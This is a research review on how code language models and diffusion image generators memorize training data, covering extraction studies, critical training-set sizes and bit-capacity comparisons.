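An experiment by Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, shows how hard it is to separate repetition from predictability. They took StarCoder2, an open family of code models, and fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on a small new dataset. The dataset had 20,000 Java files whose licences had kept them out of StarCoder2's original training data. The researchers gave the model 100 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly, both before fine-tuning and after three passes through the files. These are the results for the model with 3 billion parameters, with 1,000 passages in each row:

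| Copies in the new files | Completed before fine-tuning | Completed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% |

The model completed a quarter of the most repeated passages before it had trained on any of these files. Most such matches were licence text, which it had probably memorized from other files. Among the passages with three copies, licences made up 107 of the 120 that the model could already complete. Without the licences, it completed about 2%. The difference between the two columns is therefore a better estimate of what the model memorized from the new files than the last column alone.

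Limited model capacity probably doesn't explain the low figure in the top row. Even if the files averaged 10,000 tokens each, the new data would amount to less than a tenth of a token per parameter.

### Early extraction studies

Yang and colleagues generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens, without a prompt, with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of CodeParrot. They searched the training data for runs of at least six consecutive lines that matched the outputs exactly. About 57% of the outputs contained such a run, and together they contained 40,125 different memorized snippets. A version with 110 million parameters produced 23,574. Snippets that occurred more often in the training data also appeared more often in the outputs, with a correlation of 0.80.

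They counted only identical lines as matches because looser matching, which is common in studies of prose, would flag idioms that every programmer uses. But they didn't run the same search on similar code that CodeParrot had never seen, so nobody knows how many of the six-line matches a model could have produced by chance.

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) reported in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* that they could extract 47% of their samples from CodeGen-Mono-16B, a Python model with 16 billion parameters. They started from files with at least five duplicates on GitHub and kept only passages that a smaller CodeGen model could already complete from 100 tokens, so the 47% is not a rate for the training data as a whole. They then tested 1,000 of these passages on 17 models, using prompts of 50 tokens.

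They also concluded that code models memorize less than text models, because the text model Pythia 6.9B completed 73% of a similar set of text passages. This comparison is weak, partly because the text passages were selected using a different model. The passages also came from a data-extraction contest whose organisers had ensured that each prompt had only one continuation in the training data. A code prompt could have several, so a model might correctly reproduce a different training file and still fail the test.

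### Recent measurements

Salerno and colleagues also tested StarCoder2 on its original training data, again using heavily repeated code, in this case 1,000 Java passages with more than three duplicates each. With a 100-token prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model completed 38.9% of the passages and the 15-billion-parameter model completed 45.5%. A 250-token prompt raised the larger model's rate to 54.9%.

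Rates for less selected code are much lower. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared OLMo 3 32B and three other open models each with a reference model, in most cases an earlier checkpoint from before the training stage that included the tested code. They sampled up to 5,000 functions per dataset, each 10 to 50 lines long, and used a language model to exclude functions without meaningful logic. The prompt was the function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of preceding code. They counted an output as a near-verbatim copy if it scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of tokens and gives a perfect match a score of 1.

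On one set of Python functions, OLMo 3 32B reproduced 1.6% near-verbatim, while the earlier checkpoint used as a reference reproduced 1.2%. For Rust, the earlier checkpoint reproduced 4.3%. Across all the models and datasets, only 0.3% to 1.0% of functions were reproduced near-verbatim by the later model but not by the earlier checkpoint. This range probably underestimates total memorization, because the earlier checkpoints had trained on some of the same code or near-copies of it.

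A model can also reproduce what a function does without copying its wording. Meeus and colleagues ran the original and generated functions on the same inputs and compared the results. In one case, OLMo 3 completely rewrote a function but kept the values a programmer had assigned to particular cities. Only the later model matched the behaviour of a further 1.0% to 3.4% of functions, depending on the language, and tests for copied text missed these. Near-verbatim copying was associated with near-duplicates in the training data, and copied behaviour with functions that did similar things in different words.

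### Licences, data tables and passwords

Two studies sorted their test passages by content. The percentages are the shares of each kind that the largest model completed exactly:

| Content | CodeGen-Mono-16B, Python | StarCoder2-15B, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other stored data | 69% (93 of 135) | 81% (133 of 164) |
| Licences | 54% (7 of 13) | 76% (94 of 124) |
| Program logic | 44% (296 of 679) | 35% (136 of 388) |
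| Documentation | 44% (38 of 86) | 30% (52 of 173) |
| Tests | 43% (37 of 87) | 8% (4 of 50) |

Licences and stored data were the easiest to extract, but program logic made up the largest group of extracted passages in both studies because the samples contained so much of it. Memorization in smaller models was more skewed toward stored data. The CodeGen model with 350 million parameters completed 38% of the dictionaries (lists that pair names with values, such as country codes with countries) but only 6% of the program logic.

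The prompt also affects which memorized content a model produces. Yang and colleagues classified 381 of CodeParrot's memorized snippets, allowing each to belong to several categories. Licence or copyright text appeared in 57% of them, statements that import other software in 34%, and configuration settings in 10%. Output without a prompt tends to begin the way files begin, which makes licences and imports more likely. When the team used function definitions as prompts, licences were just as common, but the number of snippets with error-handling code rose from 9 to 32.

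The 20,000 unprompted outputs also contained 914 email addresses, 25 keys and 25 internet addresses that matched the training data. Removing such details before training helps only with the kinds that developers look for. The developers of the original StarCoder had replaced email addresses in its training data, and one output had a substitute address in place of the one on GitHub, but the cryptocurrency addresses next to it were intact.

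### Code and prose in the same model

The fairest comparison of code with prose uses one model trained on both. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, sampled 300,000 sequences from each part of several models' training data. They gave each model 32 tokens and counted a sequence as memorized if the next 32 matched exactly. Their counts give these rates, where the OLMo 3 figures are averages over 15 sets of code and 24 sets of web pages:

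| Model | Code | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.4% | 1.6% |

Every model completed more of the code than of the web text, but model size mattered less for code. From the smaller to the larger OpenLLaMA model, for instance, the completion rate rose by about a fifth for code and doubled for web text. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more prose because they understand language better. Size may also matter less for code because a small model can already complete much of the routine code. The study had no comparison with unseen text, and 32 tokens is a short match for code, so the models probably completed some of these sequences without having memorized them.

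The results of Meeus and colleagues fit the second explanation. After they excluded functions that the earlier checkpoint could also reproduce, near-verbatim memorization was up to 50% lower in OLMo 3 7B than in the 32B model, a larger gap than in the table.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models memorize more of their fine-tuning data, but this was true only for passages with more than three copies. Fine-tuning raised the completion rate for those passages by 37 percentage points in the smallest StarCoder2 model and 31 in the largest. For passages with one, two or three copies, the largest model gained more.

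No experiment on code has varied the amount of training data while holding everything else fixed, as Wei and colleagues did for prose. The nearest thing is the CodeGen family, whose developers trained each model in three stages. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested the 2-billion-parameter model after each one, on their Python passages and on passages from the Pile, the mostly English collection used in the first stage:

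| Latest training data | Python passages completed | Pile passages completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 7.7% | 57.5% |
| Code in several languages | 20.4% | 31.0% |
| Python only | 30.3% | 20.2% |

Each stage raised the number of training tokens per parameter, but extraction rose for Python and fell for the Pile. Whether it rose or fell depended on what the added data contained. The last Python figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the passages using that same model, but this doesn't affect the decline for the Pile.

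### Fill-in-the-middle training

Programmers often insert code between existing lines, so developers train many code models to fill gaps. In fill-in-the-middle training, they split a document at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, then move the middle to the end and put special markers between the parts. The model still predicts one token at a time from left to right, but by the time it reaches the middle, it has already processed the text on both sides. StarCoder, Code Llama and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained this way.

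von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, tested its effect on memorization with a pair of 3-billion-parameter models. They trained one in the ordinary order and the other largely with fill-in-the-middle, each on about 103 billion tokens, so the ratio was the same. The data were prose, not code. About 95% was web text, and the rest consisted of excerpts from old books, which they repeated between 1 and 128 times.

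With 100 tokens of prefix and no suffix, 3,279 passages of 32 tokens had an extraction probability of at least 0.1% in the ordinary model, compared with 2,230 in the fill-in-the-middle model. The ordinary model was better at long exact continuations. The fill-in-the-middle model more often recovered parts of a passage, and it overtook the ordinary model on short passages with many copies, though longer passages needed more copies for this to happen. The likely reason is that fill-in-the-middle training cut each copy at different points, spreading the repetitions over many arrangements of the text, whereas ordinary training repeated the same sequence every time.

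Text after the gap helped the model less than text before it. When the researchers divided 100 tokens of context between the two sides, the model predicted the missing passage best with all of them before the gap. Replacing the true prefix with unrelated text nearly eliminated memorized output, while replacing the suffix reduced it much less.

The suffix may matter more in code, where later lines often show which variables the missing part must define. StarCoder2 was trained to fill gaps, but the tests used only prefixes, so they may have missed passages that the model would reproduce when an editing tool sends it the text on both sides.

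### A sorting function and a strange comment

Suppose a model exactly reproduces 50 tokens from each of two training files. One passage is a standard sorting function, and the other is a comment (a note for human readers) explaining why an invoicing program must skip the second Tuesday in March.

A model that has learned the sorting method and the usual variable names might give each correct token a probability of 95%. The chance of producing all 50 tokens is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, which is well above the 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for books. Encoding the function with such a model takes only about 4 bits, so the parameters need to store almost nothing about this particular file. The model may have memorized the function from thousands of other files, but the match can't show that.

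The comment is much harder to guess. If general knowledge gave each token a probability of 20%, the chance of guessing all 50 would be about 1 in 10³⁵, equivalent to about 116 bits that the model could not have predicted. An exact match is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the comment and memorized it. The match doesn't show which file the comment came from, because every fork of the project may contain it. Cooper and colleagues treat near-duplicates as text the model has seen, so for them the match would show that the model memorized the content, whichever copy it came from.

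Comparing the model with one that never saw the passage would work for the comment but hardly for the sorting function, since almost any capable code model has trained on some version of it. Another approach is to alter the prompt slightly. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) did this with eight open code models, expecting performance to drop sharply on memorized material and gradually on material the models had learned to handle more generally. If someone renames a variable in the prompt and the model uses the new name throughout the sorting function, it is probably not just reproducing a stored copy. A sharp drop is harder to interpret because, as Djiré and colleagues note, it can also mean the model never learned the task well. Better evidence of memorization would be the model reproducing a detail that the task doesn't require and the prompt doesn't contain,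 such as a misspelled variable name or an unusual bug.

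## Image generators and the training-set size at which copying stops

Researchers can train a small image generator on anywhere from ten to a hundred thousand images and count how many of its outputs are copies. Nearly every output is a copy when there are very few training images, but copies become rare once the training set is large enough. In experiments, this change happens at far fewer images per parameter in larger models and also depends on the length of training, so the data-to-parameter ratio alone does not determine copying.

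### Learning to remove noise

Most of these experiments use diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, and the model predicts what the noise was. Nasr and colleagues describe the usual form:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

error = (noise − predicted noise)², summed over all pixel values

The program draws a new value of *a* each time. A value near 1 leaves the image almost intact, and a value near 0 leaves almost pure noise. After the prediction, the program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because subtracting the noise leaves the clean image.

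To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, over 18 to 250 steps in the studies described here. Stable Diffusion and similar generators also take a text prompt, which guides every step. The network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks the picture to work on its overall layout and then enlarges it to work on the details.

### Why a perfect model would only copy

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give an exact formula for the prediction with the lowest possible error on a finite training set. The best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of all the training images. If the program simply adds noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel value, the weights are:

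weight of training image i ∝ exp(−Dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Dᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and training image i, and the weights add up to 1. With a lot of noise, the weights are nearly equal, so the best guess is a blurred average of the whole training set. As the noise decreases, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight.

One training image comes to dominate early in generation, while the picture is still mostly noise. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) puts the distance between two typical CIFAR-10 images at about 39 when pixel values run from −1 to 1. If a noisy picture was made from one of the two, that image's weight is typically exp(39² / 2σ²) times the other's, where σ is the noise level. This factor is only 1.1 at σ = 80, but more than ten trillion at σ = 5, when the noise is still about ten times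 as strong as the variation in the images themselves. The remaining steps then reproduce that single training image.

A diffusion model that reached this optimum would therefore output only its training data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) mentions one exception, a training set that grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, but no real dataset is anywhere near that large. The puzzle is therefore why diffusion models produce anything new. A language model can memorize one passage and still write new text, so research on language models has to explain why they copy particular passages.

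In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) sort the proposed answers into three groups. The first, and the only one about the ratio of data to parameters, is that the network may be too small to represent the optimum. The second is that training may never reach the optimum, and the third is that the network's design may favour smoother solutions.

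### A model with one slot per training item

Several early studies, including *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu et al., 2023), found that a network copies small training sets and stops copying when the set is large enough. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* confirmed on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches that smaller networks stop copying at smaller training-set sizes. Capacity therefore matters, but these experiments do not establish that images divided by parameters is the right measure of its effect.

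Buchanan and colleagues studied a simplified case. Their data were points scattered around a few cluster centres, and their model was a formula with M adjustable centres. The model's centres can sit on the true clusters, in which case it generates new points, or on individual training points, in which case it reproduces them. They proposed that training ends in whichever arrangement gives the lower error.

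If the model stores M of the N training points, its extra error is proportional to 1 − M/N, because it has nothing stored for the rest. If it learns the true clusters instead, its extra error doesn't depend on M. Copying should therefore take over once M exceeds a fixed fraction of N. In trained models, that fraction was about four-fifths, which would be 160 stored points for a training set of 200. The theory predicts that the threshold is proportional to N, but the figure of four-fifths depends on a weighting of noise levels that the researchers fitted to their results.

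Every centre has the same number of parameters, so a fixed fraction means a fixed ratio of training items to parameters. But this model has a separate slot for each item it might store, whereas a U-Net uses the same parameters to process every image.

### The critical training-set size

In the larger experiment with real networks, Pai and colleagues trained U-Nets of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, on training sets of twelve sizes, from 10 to 100,000 images. The images were 64 pixels square and came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For each combination of network size and training-set size, they trained four models on different random selections of images.

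The main measurement is how much information a generated image gives about which of the models produced it. One image is enough to identify the model if each model copies its own training set, but it gives almost no information if all the models have learned the same general picture of the data. In the experiments, this information stayed high for small training sets, dropped over a range of sizes and then declined in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training images.

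To describe the drop, Pai and colleagues start from a much simpler model that learns only how the coordinates of its data vary together. If the data has d coordinates, this model abruptly stops memorizing when the training set reaches d items. Real networks change gradually, so the researchers assume that different parts of the data behave like groups of different sizes, each with its own stopping point. The critical training-set size, N_c, is the stopping point of a typical group. A direct count of copies agrees well with N_c. About half of the outputs were copies when the training set was a quarter of N_c, and almost none were when it was slightly larger than N_c.

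The direct count used a test common in this field, which counts an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The test misses copies of duplicated images, because when a training image occurs twice, a perfect copy is equally close to both.

The fitted relationship for ImageNet is a power law:

N_c = 603 × (parameters ÷ 32 million)^0.345

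| Parameters | Critical number of images | Images per million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million | 350 | 52 |
| 20 million | 511 | 26 |
| 44 million | 673 | 15 |
| 83 million | 836 | 10 |

If critical size grew in proportion to parameters (an exponent of 1), the last column would be constant. Instead it falls by a factor of five, because doubling the critical size takes about 7.5 times as many parameters. At a ratio of 15 images per million parameters, the smallest model would have about 100 training images, and roughly half of its outputs would be copies. The largest would have about 1,250 images, 1.5 times its critical size, and would hardly copy at all.

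The linear estimate of Buchanan and colleagues corresponds to an exponent of 1. Extrapolating from the smallest network with that exponent would give the largest network a critical training-set size of about 4,300 images instead of 836. Druv Pai and Yi Ma worked on both papers, and the newer one describes the earlier setting as a toy.

The other three datasets also gave exponents far below 1:

| Training images | Exponent | N_c at 6.7 million parameters | N_c at 44 million parameters |
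|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 64 pixels square | 0.345 | 350 | 673 |
| FFHQ (faces), 64 pixels square | 0.488 | 485 | 1,220 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels square | 0.409 | 850 | 1,842 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes), 32 pixels square | 0.314 | 1,093 | 1,979 |

The estimates for faces and clothes rest on only three network sizes each. For networks of the same size, the critical number of images varies by a factor of about three between datasets. It is higher for the two datasets of small images, as expected if images with fewer pixels take less capacity to store, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

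The law predicts copying fairly well within the range of sizes that Pai and colleagues tested. Using only the three smaller ImageNet networks, they predicted that 22% of the largest network's outputs would be copies after training on 400 images, and 3.3% after training on 630. The measured rates were 17% and 2.7%.

The exponent of about one-third probably reflects how they enlarged the network. On ImageNet, the critical training-set size was close to 5.3 images per channel in the network's first layers (its width) at all four network sizes. They increased the width and the number of layers together, so the parameter count grew roughly as the cube of the width. If they had only widened the network, the parameter count would have grown roughly as the square of the width, and the exponent would have been nearer one-half, provided the critical size still followed the width. There may therefore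 be no single exponent that relates critical size to parameter count.

### Copying starts late in training

A network large enough to copy its training set starts doing so only after some training. Bonnaire and colleagues trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities, and generated 10,000 pictures at intervals to check for copies. Good pictures appeared after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies appeared only after about 300 steps per training image, which would be around step 307,000 with 1,024 images and step 2.5 million with 8,192.

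Between those two points, the model generates good new pictures even though it has the capacity to copy. By these figures, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images starts copying before its pictures are good, so it has no such interval.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in much larger networks. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. By the end, all the outputs were copies for the smaller sets, but only 1% were for the largest. Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the low rate, because storing all 16,384 images uncompressed would take about 400 million bits, or 0.8 bits per parameter, which is less than most capacities measured in language models. When Favero and colleagues stopped the run on the largest set just before copying would have begun,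 they found no copies among 32,768 outputs, and image quality was at its best.

They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs and generated faces from both using the same starting noise. Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical faces, so they had evidently learned features shared by both sets. Once copying began, their outputs diverged, and each model's faces became more like those in its own training set.

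Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether this delay occurs because a larger set gives each image fewer repetitions in the same number of steps. They used every training image in every step, so that all the models had seen each image equally often. The training time before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images.

The better explanation is that copying requires the model to learn local detail, which networks learn after broad, smooth patterns. Close to each training image, the optimal denoiser pulls sharply towards that image, and the model has to learn this behaviour to copy it. Each image also contributes only 1/N of the average error, so fitting its particular detail reduces that error less as the set grows, while all the images together train the model on what they have in common. A passage's share of training plays a similar role in language models. Favero and colleagues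 derive the proportionality for kernel regression, a simplified kind of learning, where it gives a lower limit on the time needed to fit such details.

Marion and Wu repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, using models with 3 million to 201 million parameters. The number of training steps before copying began was again proportional to the number of training images, and larger models started copying sooner. Doubling the number of images processed per step halved the number of steps before copying began. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, also made copying start sooner, but less than proportionally.

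The researchers conclude that the ratio of model capacity to sample size does not fully explain how these image generators behave. Adding training images delayed copying and improved the pictures, while adding parameters hastened copying but also improved the pictures. If only the ratio mattered, adding parameters would have made the pictures worse, just as removing images would.

### One network, three exponents

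The choice of when to stop training also changes how the critical size grows with the number of parameters. Bonnaire and colleagues varied the width of their U-Net, which gave models of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved the time to good pictures and also halved the time to copying. Together with their analysis of a simplified network, this leads to three different exponents:

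| When training stops | Critical number of images | Exponent in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the pictures are good | About the same for every model | 0 |
| After the same number of steps for every model | Proportional to width | About 0.5 |
| Never (simplified network) | Proportional to the number of hidden units | 1 |

Pai and colleagues' experiment belongs in the middle row. They trained every model with fewer than about 6,500 images for the same 10,000 steps, and all their critical sizes are below that number. On ImageNet, they found that the critical size follows width, as the timing rule predicts. The exponent of 0.345 may therefore partly measure how fast wider networks memorize, rather than how much they could hold. But the match could be a coincidence, because they used a different optimizer from Bonnaire and colleagues and adjusted the updates to the network's width. Training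 the same networks ten times as long would settle the question, because the critical sizes would rise tenfold if time was the limit but hardly change if capacity was.

*Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) also notes that the number of passes through the training set partly determines the size at which copying stops. All its models had the same training budget, so those with small training sets went through them many more times. With 512 cosmology training images, 34% of a smaller U-Net's outputs were new, compared with 17% for a larger one. With 1,024 images, the figures were 100% and 84%.

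According to Marion and Wu, the timing rule largely explains why big commercial generators rarely copy. At 300 steps per image, copying from a set of 160 million images would take 48 billion steps. The number of steps per image surely differs for other networks and optimizers, but the conclusion would hold even if that figure were far off. However, it applies to typical images that occur once in the training set, and most of the images that people have extracted from large generators are not of that kind.

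### The bits available per image in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image generator that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2023, has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. That is 0.18 images per parameter, or about 5.6 parameters per image. Even if all 32 bits of each parameter stored training data, the model could hold only 178 bits per image. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the highest figure measured in language models, it could hold 20 bits per image, fewer than the 28 needed to give each image its own number.

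The model therefore does not contain the average training image in any recognizable form, but as with books, it could still contain particular ones. Stable Diffusion compresses each picture to 16,384 numbers, which a separate decoder turns into an image 512 pixels square. If a copy requires 8 bits per number, it takes up about 131,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 24,000 copies, or 0.015% of the training set.

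Both assumptions are rough, and a recognizable copy may need much less than 8 bits per number. Even so, the arithmetic clearly shows that the model could store a few hundred pictures but not most of its training set.

The critical training-set size also suggests that copies should be very rare among Stable Diffusion's outputs. The ImageNet law, extrapolated to 890 million parameters, puts that size at about 1,900 images, and Stable Diffusion was trained on over 80,000 times as many. However, the law was fitted to small networks and small images, so this is a long extrapolation.

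### What Nasr and colleagues recovered

The researchers picked the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, because the model was most likely to copy these. They used each image's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from it, 175 million in all. Pictures generated from different random noise normally differ, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers treated them as a probable copy and compared them with the training data.

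This yielded 94 training images by a strict distance test and 109 when the researchers also inspected the candidates by eye. Most of these images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject, 17% were products for sale and 14% logos or posters.

The 109 images are 0.03% of those Nasr and colleagues tried, and an even smaller share of the training set. The true number of memorized images could be much higher, because the search left out almost all of the training data and could miss an image that appeared in fewer than 2% of the attempts. The duplicate counts also need care, because the researchers selected for duplication. They describe their result for the number of duplicates per extracted image as an upper bound.

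Duplication alone may not explain the copies. An image with 100 near-duplicates has the same share of the training set as a single image in a set of 1.6 million, which is far larger than any critical size these experiments suggest. The prompt probably explains much of the rest. "Ann Graham Lotz" matches very few captions, so one photograph can dominate the pictures that fit the prompt even though it is a negligible part of the training set. Follow-up work by Somepalli and colleagues in 2023 supports this. According to the summary in Sharma and Martiniani's *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), text conditioning mattered about as much as duplication, and models without prompts copied much less.

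Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 1,000 most duplicated training images from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and recovered 23. That rate is about 70 times the rate for Stable Diffusion, but the two are hard to compare because the Stable Diffusion test used 350,000 images, including many that were duplicated much less.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers tried to extract unusual images, meaning those least similar to their nearest neighbours in the training set. They extracted three of the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's data, each of which occurred only once, but none of the 10,000 most unusual in Stable Diffusion's. To explain the difference, they point to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. All three would favour copying, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

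### Rare copies beyond the critical size

Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 still copy images when the training set is well past the critical size. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a random 25,000 of the 50,000 images, and recovered 1,280 training images from about a million outputs. They counted each training image only once, so at least one output in 820 was a copy. The highest critical size that Pai and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 is 2,380 images, for a network with 83 million parameters. That is about a tenth of the number of images each of the 16 models was trained on.

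The two results are compatible. Pai and colleagues checked 256 outputs from each model, or about 1,000 for each combination of network and training-set size. A rate of one in 820 would produce one or two copies in 1,000 outputs, and often none. The critical training-set size is therefore the size at which copying stops being common. The studies also differ in training length and in how they recognize a copy, so their rates are not directly comparable.

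Copies were even rarer in two released CIFAR-10 models trained on the whole dataset. A million outputs from one model contained copies of 232 different images, and a million from the other contained copies of 301.

Duplicate images explain only part of this copying. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of images they recovered fell from 1,280 to 986. Lee and colleagues had cut copying in language models more than tenfold by removing repeated text. Nasr and colleagues expect deduplication to help more with large web datasets, where the link between duplication and extraction was much stronger.

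Some images seem to be easier to memorize regardless of the model. The researchers also tested a StyleGAN, an older type of generator that never receives training images directly and learns only from a second network that tries to distinguish its outputs from real pictures. It copied 361 CIFAR-10 images, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models had copied. If the models memorized images at random, the overlap would be about ten. The ratio of training data to parameters cannot explain why the same images were copied, because it has one value for the whole training set.

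### Extraction without prompts

Later attacks need less information about the training data. Sharma and Martiniani describe a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues that sorts a model's own outputs into groups and uses the groups in place of prompts. Their own simpler method, cyclic denoising, adds noise to a picture, lets the model remove it, and feeds the result back in, up to 10,000 times. Most pictures keep changing from one cycle to the next, but once the process reaches a memorized image, that image may come back for hundreds or thousands of cycles.

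Starting from an unrelated photograph and using no prompt, they recovered two living-room scenes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one of which lasted more than 2,000 cycles. Somepalli and colleagues had earlier traced both scenes to duplicated training images. Online shops use these rooms as templates and paste different artworks onto the wall. The layout stayed fixed from cycle to cycle while the artwork changed. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where the model memorizes the part that templated near-duplicates share. With less noise per cycle, the method mostly recovered logos and placeholder graphics from web shops.

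Sharma and Martiniani also used the method to distinguish stored pictures from general knowledge. They used a prompt to reach the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, then removed the prompt and continued for 1,000 cycles. The photograph remained at the end of four of five runs. The prompt "Abbey Road album cover" produced pictures that resembled the cover but never matched it, and they dissolved within a few cycles once the prompt was removed.

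From a CIFAR-10 model, the method recovered a car that Nasr and colleagues had also extracted, and then the car's mirror image. The mirror image probably appeared because the developers randomly flipped images during training, which adds a mirrored version of each picture to the set. If so, the number of images in the original dataset is lower than the number of different pictures the model was trained on.

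Sharma and Martiniani used reverse image search to confirm that the images they recovered from Stable Diffusion were training images. They present these images as a selection and don't estimate how many the model has memorized. Their work shows that someone can recover training images without knowing any captions, but it doesn't update the 2023 count. Stable Diffusion v1.4 is also an old model, and current generators may copy at quite different rates.

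## Comparing text, code and images on one scale

Llama 3.1 70B had 214 training tokens per parameter, and Stable Diffusion had 0.18 training images per parameter. The first number is about 1,200 times the second, but an image contains far more information than a token, so the comparison doesn't show which model had more to store per parameter. Code and prose are easier to compare because both are measured in tokens, although a token of routine code carries less information than a token of prose.

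A common scale would measure both the data and the model in bits:

data-to-capacity ratio = (training items × bits per item) ÷ (parameters × bits per parameter)

A model with a ratio of 1 has just enough room for its training data, and a model with a ratio of 10 has room for a tenth of it. This scale works well for text without duplicates, where Morris and colleagues found that predictions of new text began to improve again at a ratio of about 1. For image generators, neither the bits per item nor the bits per parameter are known.

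### A passage and a picture in bits

Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it takes 15 bits to specify one token and 750 to specify a 50-token passage. With a good model of English, the passage takes only about 200 bits, at 1 bit per character. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, those 200 bits would use the capacity of about 56 parameters.

*A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) likewise treats a small CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 tokens, one for each colour value of each pixel, each with 256 possible values. At 8 bits per token, the image takes 24,576 bits, about 33 times as many as the passage takes when encoded without any knowledge of English. This is an upper limit, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

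A copied image doesn't have to match the original in every value, and a rougher copy takes fewer bits. Under a standard formula from information theory, a copy at distance d from the original would take at most log₂(s ÷ d) bits per value if the values varied independently with standard deviation s. On a scale from 0 to 1, s is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10, judging by the typical distance Pai and colleagues report between two pictures. A copy at a distance of 0.03 would take about 9,400 bits, and one at 0.1 about 4,100. The true figures are lower because the values are not independent, but how much lower is unknown.

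Because of these gaps, the estimates can't establish whether Stable Diffusion or Llama 3.1 70B has more training data relative to its capacity. If Stable Diffusion can hold 3.6 bits per parameter and a copy of an image takes 131,000 bits, its data-to-capacity ratio is about 6,500, compared with about 240 for Llama. This is the opposite of what the ratios in tokens and images suggest. But if a recognizable copy takes only 1,000 bits, Stable Diffusion's ratio is 50, which is lower than Llama's. The two models would have equal ratios at about 4,800 bits per image.

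Converting to bits also doesn't explain why larger image generators stop copying at fewer images per parameter. Counting uncompressed pixels and 3.6 bits per parameter, Pai and colleagues' critical training-set sizes for ImageNet correspond to a ratio of 1.4 for their smallest network and 0.28 for their largest. The conversion multiplies every figure for a dataset by the same constant, so the ratio still falls fivefold.

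### What counts as a copy

Tests on text usually require identical tokens, whereas tests on images allow some distance. If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture were one step brighter, none of its 3,072 tokens would match the original, but the distance would be only 0.004 and nobody could see the change. In text, one wrong token can turn a phone number into another person's number.

*A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model* uses both kinds of test on its generated images. The first measures the share of tokens that match a training image, and the second compares the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images. Buchanan and colleagues, who also use the second test, describe it as relatively strict.

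Loosening the criterion can greatly increase the count. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training data, with these extraction rates:

| Decoding | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling, with a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

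The loosest test finds about four times as many sequences as the strictest. Lucky guesses don't explain the increase, because the rates stayed near zero on 5,000 Wikipedia sequences written after the model's training data was collected.

Llama 2 70B had 4,324 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby*, of which 1,606 qualified only when the test allowed edits. In 1,289 of those, top-k sampling could never produce the exact wording, because at least one correct token fell outside the 40 most probable. The model had a 78% chance of producing one passage nearly verbatim, and a reader would regard the output as a copy because only the spacing around a dash differed.

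### Diffusion models that write text

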